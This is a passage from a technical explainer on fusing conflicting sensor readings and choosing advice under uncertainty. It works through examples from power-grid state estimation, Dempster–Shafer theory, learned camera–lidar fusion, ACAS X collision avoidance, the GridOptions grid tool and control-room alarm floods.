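Here Σ means "add up over all gauges", zᵢ is the reading of gauge i, σᵢ is its standard deviation and x is the estimate. The deviations are −10.7, −8.7 and 19.3, so J is about 141. This is far above 5.99, the 5 percent threshold for three readings and one estimated value, so random error is not a credible explanation for the disagreement.

The software removes the reading with the largest deviation, 130, and repeats the calculation. It should remove only one reading at a time, because the outlier has shifted the mean so far that the good gauges look bad too. The remaining two readings give an estimate of 101 and a J of 0.5, well below the new threshold of 3.84.

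Now suppose the true pressure is 101, but two gauges have failed in the same way and the three read 100, 128 and 130. The mean is 119.3 and J is again about 141. This time the only working gauge is furthest from the mean, so the software removes it. The other two give 129, again with a J of 0.5. This estimate passes the final check with a stated standard deviation of 1.4, although it is wrong by 28. On Lufthansa flight 1829 the computers rejected the one working vane for a similar reason.

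Many safety systems vote instead, by taking the median, or middle reading. The median of 100, 102 and 130 is 102, and it would still be 102 if the faulty gauge read 13,000. Voting doesn't require an estimate of each gauge's precision. When all the gauges work, the median of three is only a little less precise than the mean, with a standard deviation of 1.34 here against 1.15. Voting can tolerate one arbitrary fault among three gauges or two among five. But it also fails when most of the gauges are wrong in the same direction. For example, the median of 100, 128 and 130 is 128.

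### State estimation in a power grid

Voting is of limited use in a power grid because the grid has few duplicate meters. Its meters measure different things in different places, but the laws of electricity relate their readings. For instance, the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out, apart from small losses. A state estimator, the kind of program that was not working at MISO before the 2003 blackout, uses these relationships to check the measurements against each other.

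The usual method is weighted least squares. The program searches for the state x that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

In a grid, x lists the size and phase angle of the voltage at every substation. Each zᵢ is a measurement, σᵢ is its standard deviation, and hᵢ(x) is what that meter should read if the state were x. The program starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it until the estimate stops changing. J then has the same role as for the gauges, with a threshold that depends on how many more measurements than unknowns there are.

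For example, a substation has one incoming and two outgoing lines, and each line's meter has a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. The incoming meter reads 340 megawatts and the outgoing meters read 180 and 122, so the incoming reading exceeds the outgoing total by 38 megawatts. Least squares adjusts each reading by 12.7 megawatts, which gives a J of about 120, against a threshold of 3.84.

One of the meters is almost certainly wrong, but the calculation cannot identify it, because changing any one of the three readings by 38 would restore the balance. Locating an error takes more redundancy than detecting it, and a second meter on each outgoing line would provide enough. If those meters read 181 and 121, the incoming meter is probably the faulty one.

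The program also needs an accurate model of how the grid is connected. If the model lists an open circuit breaker as closed, correct meters can fail the test, and removing them makes the estimate worse. Coordinated false data can also pass residual tests such as the J check.

### When errors go together

All these calculations assume that one sensor's error reveals nothing about another's. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two gauges, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the mean of n equally good gauges is then:

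σ² · (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) / n

If three gauges each have a standard deviation of 2 and ρ is 0.8, their mean has a standard deviation of 1.86. Software that assumes independence would calculate 1.15. Even with a thousand gauges, the mean's standard deviation would only fall to 1.79.

Correlation also makes the result of the residual test look better. J would average 2 over many sets of readings from sound, independent gauges, but 0.4 for the correlated gauges, because they share most of their error and so differ less from each other. A shared error of 28 in all three gauges would not change J.

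Correlation can come from shared data as well as common surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues warn that two estimates may rely on the same map, or one may already include the other's measurements. For example, control room 1 might send its estimate to control room 2, which combines it with its own and sends the result back. If control room 1 then treats that result as new evidence, it counts its own data twice. Sending only new measurements helps, but an organisation that receives a finished estimate often can't tell what went into it.

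Covariance intersection is a cautious method for combining estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. For two estimates m₁ and m₂ with variances P₁ and P₂, it calculates:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

m = P · (ω·m₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)·m₂/P₂)

Covariance intersection gives the two estimates weights of ω and 1 − ω. The software chooses ω, between 0 and 1, to make the combined estimate's uncertainty as small as possible. Because the weights add up to one, the method never counts the same evidence twice. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would halve the variance, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1.

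With a single quantity, covariance intersection can never do better than the more precise of the two estimates. It becomes more useful with several quantities. For example, if one radar locates an aircraft with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre north to south and 10 east to west, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 kilometres in both directions. Assuming independence would give 1.0. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* describes such a gap as the precision lost by not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure the correlation where possible.

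This caution protects only against overconfidence from double counting, and the method still needs each source's stated variance to reflect its actual error. Given the two faulty gauges at 128 and 130, it would produce an estimate of 129 with a standard deviation of 2. That standard deviation is slightly larger than before, but the estimate is still wrong by 28.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and Zadeh's objection

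Some conflicting readings support different explanations that cannot be averaged, such as a breaker being open or closed. Ordinary probability must be divided fully between the two, so 50 percent for each can mean either that the evidence is balanced or that there is none. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can distinguish these cases because a source may assign part of its support, called mass, to a set of possibilities, such as "open or closed", without dividing it between them.

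In Dempster-Shafer theory, a status signal might assign a mass of 0.7 to "closed" and 0.3 to "open or closed", where the 0.3 represents "don't know". The theory then gives two figures for each answer. Belief is the mass that definitely supports the answer, and plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it. "Closed" has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1, while "open" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3.

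Dempster's rule combines two independent sources:

m(X) = [Σ m₁(Y)·m₂(Z)] / (1 − κ), adding up all pairs Y and Z whose overlap is exactly X

κ = Σ m₁(Y)·m₂(Z), adding up all pairs Y and Z with no overlap

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses from the two sources, m(X) is the combined mass on X, and κ is the conflict, the share of the combined mass that falls on contradictions. The rule discards this share and scales up the rest to add to 1. Suppose a second signal gives 0.6 to "open" and 0.4 to "don't know". The conflict is then 0.42, and after scaling, "closed" gets 0.48, "open" 0.31 and "don't know" 0.21.

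In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which the scaling produces an odd result. His example involved two doctors, but the same numbers can be applied to two diagnostic programs in a process plant. One program assigns 0.99 to a leaking valve and 0.01 to a cracked pipe. The other assigns 0.99 to a failed pump and 0.01 to the cracked pipe. They overlap only on the cracked pipe, whose combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which is also 0.0001, and makes the cracked pipe certain even though both programs gave it only 0.01.

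Dezert and Smarandache show in *DSmT* that C comes out certain for any positive masses the sources give it, as long as each source gives zero to the option the other rates most likely. They call this result absurd and propose a different rule.

One defence is that the inputs are at fault. The first program gave the pump a mass of zero, which rules it out, and the second did the same to the valve. If both are right, only the pipe remains. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. The result depends entirely on those zeros. If each program instead gives 0.98 to the fault it rates most likely and 0.01 to each alternative, the valve and the pump each get just under 50 percent and the pipe gets half a percent. A mass of zero is rarely justified for real sensors or programs.

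The usual way to act on this defence is to discount each source before combining them, by moving part of its mass to "don't know". R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through a remodelled version in the spirit of Rolf Haenni, who defended the rule. In that version, the odds are 50 to 1 that one of the two favoured diagnoses is right, and the minor diagnosis that both sources share has a plausibility of only 0.019.

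*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that two equally reliable sources can still conflict, and that discounting must not become an ad hoc fix after a strange result appears. This warning is fair, but it does not apply when an engineer sets the discount beforehand from each source's record.

Another reply is to stop hiding the conflict. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes Philippe Smets's proposal to leave out the scaling, on the view that the true answer may not be on the list. Dezert and Smarandache's hybrid rule keeps the list and moves the belief assigned to each contradiction to an "either–or" answer, such as "valve or pump". *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) prefers possibility theory, which also gives two measures for each answer, because it exposes the conflict.

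| Method | A (valve) | B (pump) | C (pipe) | Undecided or in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaging | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, each source discounted by 10% | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Smets's unscaled rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Dezert and Smarandache's hybrid rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

An operator could act on the last two rows, which amount to "the programs' results conflict, so check the valve and the pump". Averaging points to the same two components, but its zero in the last column wrongly suggests that nothing is in doubt. Whichever rule a designer picks, the tool should keep and display κ, and it may also help to show each source's result.

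### Learned fusion

In the methods described so far, engineers specify each sensor's precision. Neural networks can learn it from examples instead, which is useful for cameras and lidar (laser scanners), whose errors are hard to put into a formula. Much of the recent work is on self-driving cars, where a common design converts camera and lidar data into a shared overhead map of the surroundings and detects objects on it. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that this works well in good conditions but deteriorates substantially when data from one sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes a recurring failure in which combining a sound sensor with a corrupted one gives a worse result than using the sound sensor alone.

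Some networks represent conflict explicitly. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion*, have a separate network for each source produce Dempster–Shafer-style masses, including one for "don't know". They measure the conflict between two sources as:

DC = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ| · (1 − u₁)·(1 − u₂)

Here pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the two sources give to answer k, and u₁ and u₂ are their "don't know" masses. The conflict is large only if the sources disagree and both are confident. The method discounts each source according to its conflict with the others, then averages the results. On Zadeh's example, at the strictest setting shown, the method assigns 0.99 to "don't know".

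To test this, Bezirganyan and colleagues replaced one source in each test case with data from the wrong class, then checked whether the model's uncertainty rose. A score of 1 means that uncertainty perfectly separated conflicting from normal cases, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored 1.00, 0.80 and 0.71 on three datasets, but only 0.57 and 0.53 on the other two. It failed where at least one source already had high uncertainty, because the formula then gives a low value for conflict. The older methods did worse on most datasets and scored about 0.35 on one, which means their uncertainty tended to be lower when the sources conflicted.

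Dempster's rule is still in use. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) uses it on the grounds that the scaling penalises inconsistent evidence. But under this rule, adding a source can never increase the "don't know" mass, however sharply that source disagrees. If two sources each give 0.9 to opposite answers and 0.1 to "don't know", the combined "don't know" is only 0.053. The emotion model also calculates the average conflict between its sources separately, which would warn operators of the disagreement if the tool showed it to them.

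Other networks learn which sensor to use. In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) built a detector with one branch for cameras, one for lidar and one for both. For each possible object, a router picks a branch based on the data around the object and general conditions such as weather and light. They trained the router by deliberately degrading one sensor and rewarding the router for choosing the other. They compared detectors on a standard driving dataset and on versions of it with bad weather or glare. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects and places them correctly, on a scale from 0 to 100.

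| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion | Both, always fused | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| CMT | Both, always fused | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | Both, branch chosen per object | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

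The router helped a lot in fog, where SARFusion beat the best competitor by 7.8 points, and a little in snow, where the margin was 1.3 points. It hardly mattered in clear conditions, since a version that always used the fused branch scored 70.7. The three branches need a good way to choose between them, because the score fell to 52.4 when Zhao and colleagues left out the router.

Losing a sensor altogether reduces accuracy more. *MambaFusion* (2026) trained a detector while randomly switching off inputs. The detector kept 85 percent of its normal precision score without cameras but only 67 percent without lidar, which supplies most of the information about distance. The tool should show the operator when it has lost a sensor.

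In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, a network that estimates each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, while a strong competitor lost about 5. These improvements are mostly against faults that leave a recognisable trace, such as fog in an image or missing laser points. A frozen gauge is harder to detect because each of its readings looks normal. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) handles corruption of the cameras, lidar or both, but leaves several kinds of corruption at once to future work. Benchmarks for cars also provide little evidence about control rooms, which have different sensors and far fewer recorded failures.

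Designers can use a neural network and a Kalman filter together. Gammelli and colleagues describe an adaptor that passes each of the network's detections to the filter as an ordinary reading with its own variance. The filter can then reject a detection that is too far from its prediction. This works only if the variance is realistic, so the developers adjust it on data that was not used to train the network, until the gaps between detections and predictions are as large as the filter calculates they should be.

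## How should a system choose its advice when the facts are uncertain and time is short?

Even a good estimate does not determine what the operator should do. Suppose the monitoring software in a process plant calculates a probability of 0.3 that a pump is faulty. Shutting the pump down causes a loss of 10, in whatever unit the plant uses. Letting it run causes no loss if it is sound and a loss of 100 if it is faulty.

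The standard rule is to recommend the action with the lowest expected cost. The software multiplies an action's cost in each possible state by the probability of that state, then adds up the results:

EC(a) = Σ b(s) · C(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s in the belief state, and C(s, a) is the cost of action a if s is the true state. Letting the pump run has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100, or 30, compared with 10 for shutting it down. The software should therefore recommend a shutdown, even though the pump is probably sound. The two actions have equal expected costs at a fault probability of 0.1. A tool that displayed only the most likely state, "pump normal", would not show the operator why a shutdown is recommended.

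### When a check is worth the delay

The operator could first send a technician to test the pump. Suppose the test is correct 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is a fault.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Probability of a fault after it | Better action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.34 | 0.79 | Shut down | 10 |
| No fault | 0.66 | 0.045 | Keep running | 4.5 |

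The expected loss, which weights each result by its probability, is 6.4 with the test and 10 for acting immediately. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 3.6, which decision theorists call the value of information. It is worth running only if the delay adds a loss of less than 3.6.

Information is valuable here only if it could change the decision. A perfect test would save 7. A test that is right 75 percent of the time would save nothing, because even after a reassuring result the probability of a fault would be 0.125, and the operator should still shut the pump down.

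The harm from waiting depends on how the fault develops in the meantime. When a faulty pump has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each minute, at the full cost of 100, the test is worthwhile if it takes seven minutes but not if it takes eight. With a fixed deadline, a result that arrives after the Last Time To Decide can't change the decision, however accurate it is.

A second test, with errors independent of the first, would save another 2.7 after a "no fault" result. After a "fault" result it would save nothing, because a contradictory second result would only bring the probability of a fault back to 0.3, and shutting down would still be right. With these costs, a second test is useful only after a "no fault" result, although operators may be tempted to double-check a "fault" result.

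### Partially observable decision processes

The pump example has one decision, with an optional test before it. In most running systems, conditions change while the operator deliberates, and each action affects which actions are possible later. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has these elements:

- the possible states of the system, s
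- the available actions, a
- a transition model, T(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the possible observations, z, and the probability O(z | s′, a) of each one
- the cost C(s, a) of each action in each state.

"Partially observable" means that the decision-maker sees observations but not the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as how long a pump has been overheating.

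After each action and observation, the software updates its belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

The sum runs over all the old states s, and N scales the new probabilities so that they add to 1. The sum is a prediction and O corrects it, as in the Kalman filter. For the pump, a "no fault" result gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for "faulty" and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for "sound". Dividing 0.03 by the total of 0.66 gives the 0.045 in the table. If a sound pump also had a 5 percent chance of developing a fault before the test, the probability of "faulty" after the same result would be 0.068.

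A solution to a POMDP is a policy, which assigns an action to every possible belief so that the total expected cost, now and later, is as low as possible. Finding the best policy exactly is rarely feasible, since there are infinitely many beliefs and every future observation creates a new branch. The problem is much easier if the state is always known. It is then an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and software can calculate the cost of each action followed by the best possible choices afterwards:

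Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is over the next actions, a′. A common shortcut, QMDP, calculates these costs as if the state were always known and then averages them over the actual belief. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. For the pump, QMDP would give testing and waiting the same score, 3 plus the cost of the delay, so it would be a poor guide to whether to send the technician. The shortcut does less harm when new readings arrive every second whatever the system advises, as they do in aircraft collision avoidance.

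### How ACAS X calculates its advice

TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds. It picks the direction, up or down, that gives more separation, then the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. Many additional rules deal with noisy data and unusual encounters. Changing them is slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the last revision took nearly six years although it contained few changes.

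For ACAS X, developers specify probabilities and penalties, and a computer works out the advice in advance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the model for vertical instructions. Its state consists of five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. There is a very large penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and a small penalty for issuing an instruction, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

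The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards. For each state one step earlier, it adds the cost of each action to the average cost of the states that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It stores these totals, uses the lowest as the cost of being in that state, and moves back another step. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes an early version that needed up to 10 million states. The calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

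The aircraft carries the finished table. Uncertainty about the present enters only in flight, when, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains, imperfect measurements turn the MDP into a POMDP. ACAS X handles this with QMDP. Every second, its tracker produces a set of possible positions and speeds with a weight for each. The system looks up the cost of every instruction for each possibility, takes the weighted average and selects the cheapest. Invented numbers show how this works for an aircraft at nearly the same altitude:

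| Advice | Cost if the other aircraft is slightly higher | Cost if it is slightly lower | Expected cost at 70:30 | Expected cost at 95:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 60 | 5 | 43.5 | 57.3 |
| Descend | 5 | 60 | 21.5 | 7.8 |
| No instruction yet | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

At 70:30, staying silent for another second has the lowest expected penalty, while at 95:5, advising "descend" does. The penalty for silence rises as the aircraft approach each other. If it rose to 40, "descend" would be the best advice even at 70:30.

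The real ACAS X table contains a delay of this kind. When two level aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher, since an early instruction might need reversing. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay. ACAS X may also stay silent when a collision is imminent and no instruction could prevent it.

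### Penalties for needless alerts and reversals

Holland and colleagues went through nine versions in fifteen months to get the costs right. The first version reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, its instructions changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. Each change presumably had the lowest expected cost at that moment, but no pilot could have followed the sequence. The developers raised the cost of a first reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite.

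The first three versions also issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS but more instructions to climb or descend, the alerts that disrupt flights most. The developers raised the general penalty for alerts and added another that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. Later versions replaced many climbs and descents with milder instructions, such as levelling off.

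An infinite cost is in effect a fixed rule, and ACAS X has others. During flight it adds costs that discourage descending near the ground, and very large costs for any instruction incompatible with the other aircraft's. TCAS sets time limits on some reversals. If one crew is not following its instruction, TCAS can reverse the other crew's only when at least ten seconds have passed since the first instruction and at least four seconds remain, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). Such rules make a system more predictable but sometimes rule out the best action. For example, a second reversal might occasionally be the only way to avoid a collision.

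Setting the costs also requires value judgements that cannot be settled by optimisation, such as how many needless alerts are acceptable to prevent one more collision. Katz and colleagues list aviation authorities, manufacturers and pilots' associations among those whose preferences developers have to balance.

### ACAS X compared with TCAS

The usual safety measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In simulations of millions of encounters, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60 percent for TCAS and 1.48 percent for a prototype of ACAS X, a reduction of 59 percent. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near collisions that the system caused, though it caused half as many as TCAS did.

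In a replay of more than 100,000 encounters in which TCAS had issued an instruction, ACAS X produced 59 percent fewer alerts according to the study's summary, but 50 percent fewer according to its detailed results. Reversals fell by about two thirds. Instructions that had to be strengthened later rose by 6 percent, because ACAS X tries the mildest adequate instruction first.

A later European evaluation found a smaller safety gain. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, evaluated the version intended for airliners in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). EUROCONTROL built the simulated encounters from over 12 million flight hours of radar data.

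| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Instructions to pilots | About 60% fewer |
| Safety benefit if pilots follow their instructions | 16–24% greater |
| Safety benefit if one of two pilots does not | About 47% greater |
| Very close encounters that trigger an instruction | 85%, against 97% |
| Encounters without a timely preliminary traffic alert | 104, against 71 |

ACAS X had a large advantage over TCAS when one pilot did not follow the instruction, as at Überlingen. This is consistent with its design, because its model does not assume a perfect response. TCAS did slightly better when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system and were between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. The very close encounters in which ACAS X gave no instruction all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS X but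 monitoring it in service and telling pilots about the missing alerts.

These safety figures come from simulation, because near collisions are too rare to count in test flights. Katz and colleagues report 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests and a nine-month trial on flights across the United States. The trial led to changes in the preliminary alerts and the tracking. European regulators approved the system in March 2025, when at least 25,000 aircraft worldwide still had TCAS.

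### Expected cost or worst case?

Worst-case choice selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. For the pump, the worst outcome is a loss of 10 if the operator shuts it down and 100 if it keeps running, so the rule always selects a shutdown. It would do so even if the chance of a fault were one in 10,000, when the expected loss from running the pump is 0.01. Under this rule, a test that could miss a fault would never be worth doing, because the rule would still select a shutdown after an all-clear. If a shutdown could also cause a loss of 100, however unlikely, the rule could not choose between the two actions.

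Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost misleads operators when the probabilities or the model are wrong. If frozen sensors led the software to put the chance of a fault at 0.05 instead of 0.3, it would recommend running the pump and calculate the expected cost as 5 when it was really 30. In 2012, ACAS X issued 38 percent more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, because its developers had not explicitly included such approaches in the model. They later developed a separate mode for them.

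Choosing for the worst case is more suitable when an attacker may be choosing the state, or when the possible harm is irreversible and can be avoided with little loss. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) analyses ACAS X as a game, which can cover every move the model allows, however unlikely. But an avoidance system that acted on every possible move would alert constantly, because almost any nearby aircraft could turn towards the one it protects.

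Power grids have long relied on a kind of worst-case rule called N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component on a list, regardless of how likely that loss is. The rule is easy to check, and *Real-time calculation and visualization of corrective actions* describes software for the Nordic grid that finds remedies satisfying it with strict mathematical guarantees. However, N-1 treats a line in the path of a storm like any other, and its basic form ignores the loss of two lines together, which the storm may make quite likely. The European project iTesla developed a risk-based alternative that accounts for sources of uncertainty such as wind and solar power, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*.

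Designers can also combine the two approaches. If the software can only estimate that the chance of a pump fault is between 0.05 and 0.3, it can calculate the expected cost using the worst value in that range. The expected cost of running the pump is then 30, so a shutdown is better. If the range is 0.001 to 0.02, the expected cost is at most 2, and the pump can stay on.

When several aircraft are close, ACAS X calculates the expected cost of each instruction separately for each aircraft, then judges the instruction by the highest of those costs. A safe distance from one aircraft therefore can't offset a likely collision with another. This method can also leave the system with no good instruction to give. In an example from Katz and colleagues, two aircraft are equally close on the left and right, turning either way is equally bad, and the system recommends no manoeuvre.

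### Offering several options

All these rules lead to a single recommendation, which the operator can accept or reject. An alternative is to show several options with the evidence for and against each, and leave the weighing to the operator. The researcher Tim Miller calls this evaluative AI. For a line that is likely to be overloaded tomorrow afternoon, a tool might display:

| Plan | Evidence for | Evidence against |
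|---|---|---|
| Switch at one substation | Reduces the load from 108% to 97% of the limit; simple to carry out | Little margin if the forecast is wrong |
| Switch at two substations | Reduces the load to 88% | More steps to coordinate |
| Wait for the next forecast | Avoids unnecessary switching | Leaves less time to prepare |

This is useful when the operator has information that the software lacks. An operator who knows that a crew is working at the second substation can reject the middle plan at once. The tool also doesn't need a preset rule for trading safety margin against simplicity.

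GridOptions, the control-room tool mentioned earlier, works on this principle. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, uses it to find ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect at substations. This costs much less than paying power stations to change their output, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software first screens all the relevant arrangements with very fast power-flow calculations. It then uses quality-diversity optimisation, which looks for good plans that differ from one another, so that the operator doesn't get several versions of the same idea. The software scores the plans on grid security and complexity. The developers report that its plans were significantly better than either no switching or the strategies operators already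 knew.

In the tool, an operator opens a forecast table that shows which lines would be overloaded, and at which hours, if nobody acted. The operator then adds the proposed strategies to the table, compares their effects and opens a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching steps. People make all the decisions and carry them out.

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room.

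| Measure | Score out of 100 | Number of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, and the other four finished after asking for some. These results suggest that the tool is easy to use, but they are weak evidence that it improves decisions. Two of the three operators who rated workload and usability were chosen because they had done especially well on the tasks, and a workload rating of zero probably means that the exercise was undemanding. Viebahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they included no case where the tool's plans were poor, so the study did not test their claim that showing several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

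A list of options can also look more varied than it is. Plans with different switching steps may all depend on the same wind forecast, and one bad forecast can then spoil them all. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's project carried out with TenneT, Koster (2025) criticises current congestion tools as "one-directional" because the operator has no part in developing the solution. A two-way tool could let operators propose their own plan or exclude a substation and see new results.

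GridOptions users have time to compare plans because they plan hours ahead, but a pilot who receives a collision warning does not. When the time available falls between these extremes, a ranked list may work better. In *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, Djartov (2025) studied pilots who must divert to another airport after an engine fire or a medical emergency. He compared models that name one airport with models that rank all the feasible ones, and found that ranking suited the problem better. If the first airport on the list turns out to be closed, the pilot can move to the second. Real emergencies provide too few examples to train such a model, so Djartov generated artificial ones and scored the airports with formulas based on expert knowledge. The quality of those formulas limits the quality of the ranking.

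## When should a system raise an alarm, stay silent or say it does not know?

A list of good options is useful only if the operator looks at it. To get the operator's attention, a tool that has found a problem must interrupt them, and they may already be dealing with another one. The tool can also stay silent, or report that it cannot tell and leave the case to the operator. ACAS X chooses between alerting and staying silent by penalizing needless alerts. Other tools also need a rule, which should depend on how rare the hazard is, how reliable the tool's probabilities are and what the operator could do with the warning.

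### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector scans a plant for a hazard that is present in 1 of every 10,000 scans. It catches 99 percent of hazards, and it gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the scans without one. A million scans would then produce these results:

| | Scans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 100 | 99 |
| No hazard | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, which is just under 1 percent. Safe scans outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than real ones. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a hazard from 0.01 percent to about 1 percent.

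Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 would make about half of them real. Requiring a second, equally accurate detector to confirm each alarm would have nearly the same effect, but only if the two detectors' errors are independent. If the same causes produce false alarms in both, the second detector removes few of them.

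Whether an alarm that is probably false is worth raising depends on the costs. If B is the loss that a warning prevents when the hazard is real, and C is the cost of a needless alarm, the tool should raise the alarm when the probability p of a hazard satisfies:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is a thousand times C, the threshold is about 0.1 percent, and alarms are justified even when 99 percent of them are false. But C rises as alarms multiply, because each one leaves less time for the others, and operators who have checked fifty false alarms may be slow to check the next.

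### Alarm floods

A detector that scans every minute with a false alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 14 false alarms a day. A hundred such detectors produce one a minute on average. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles limits from the main industry standards and guides. By those limits, the false alarms from a hundred detectors would alone use up an operator's whole capacity.

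| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. These figures are for large process plants with central control rooms, and other industries need to adjust them.

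Alarm floods in real accidents have far exceeded the limits. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fatal fire in 2022 at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. That averages roughly 50 every ten minutes, with a peak of 281 according to AIHA (2024), an occupational health association. The flood contributed to delays and mistakes while naphtha, a flammable liquid, overflowed into the fuel gas system. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994. Operators there had missed liquid building up in a vessel for several hours.

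Many alarms in a flood may be correct, because a single disturbance can push dozens of readings past their limits and each reading triggers its own alarm. More accurate detectors would not prevent this, but grouping the alarms by cause might help. Designers can also remove alarms that require no action. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

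Plants have found the limits much harder to meet during an upset than during normal operation. When Honeywell (2005) surveyed 37 consoles, about a third met the target for normal operation, but only two came close to the target for upsets. Practice may have improved since then. After the Toledo fire, the refinery began tracking every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes and reviewing each case, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 21*.

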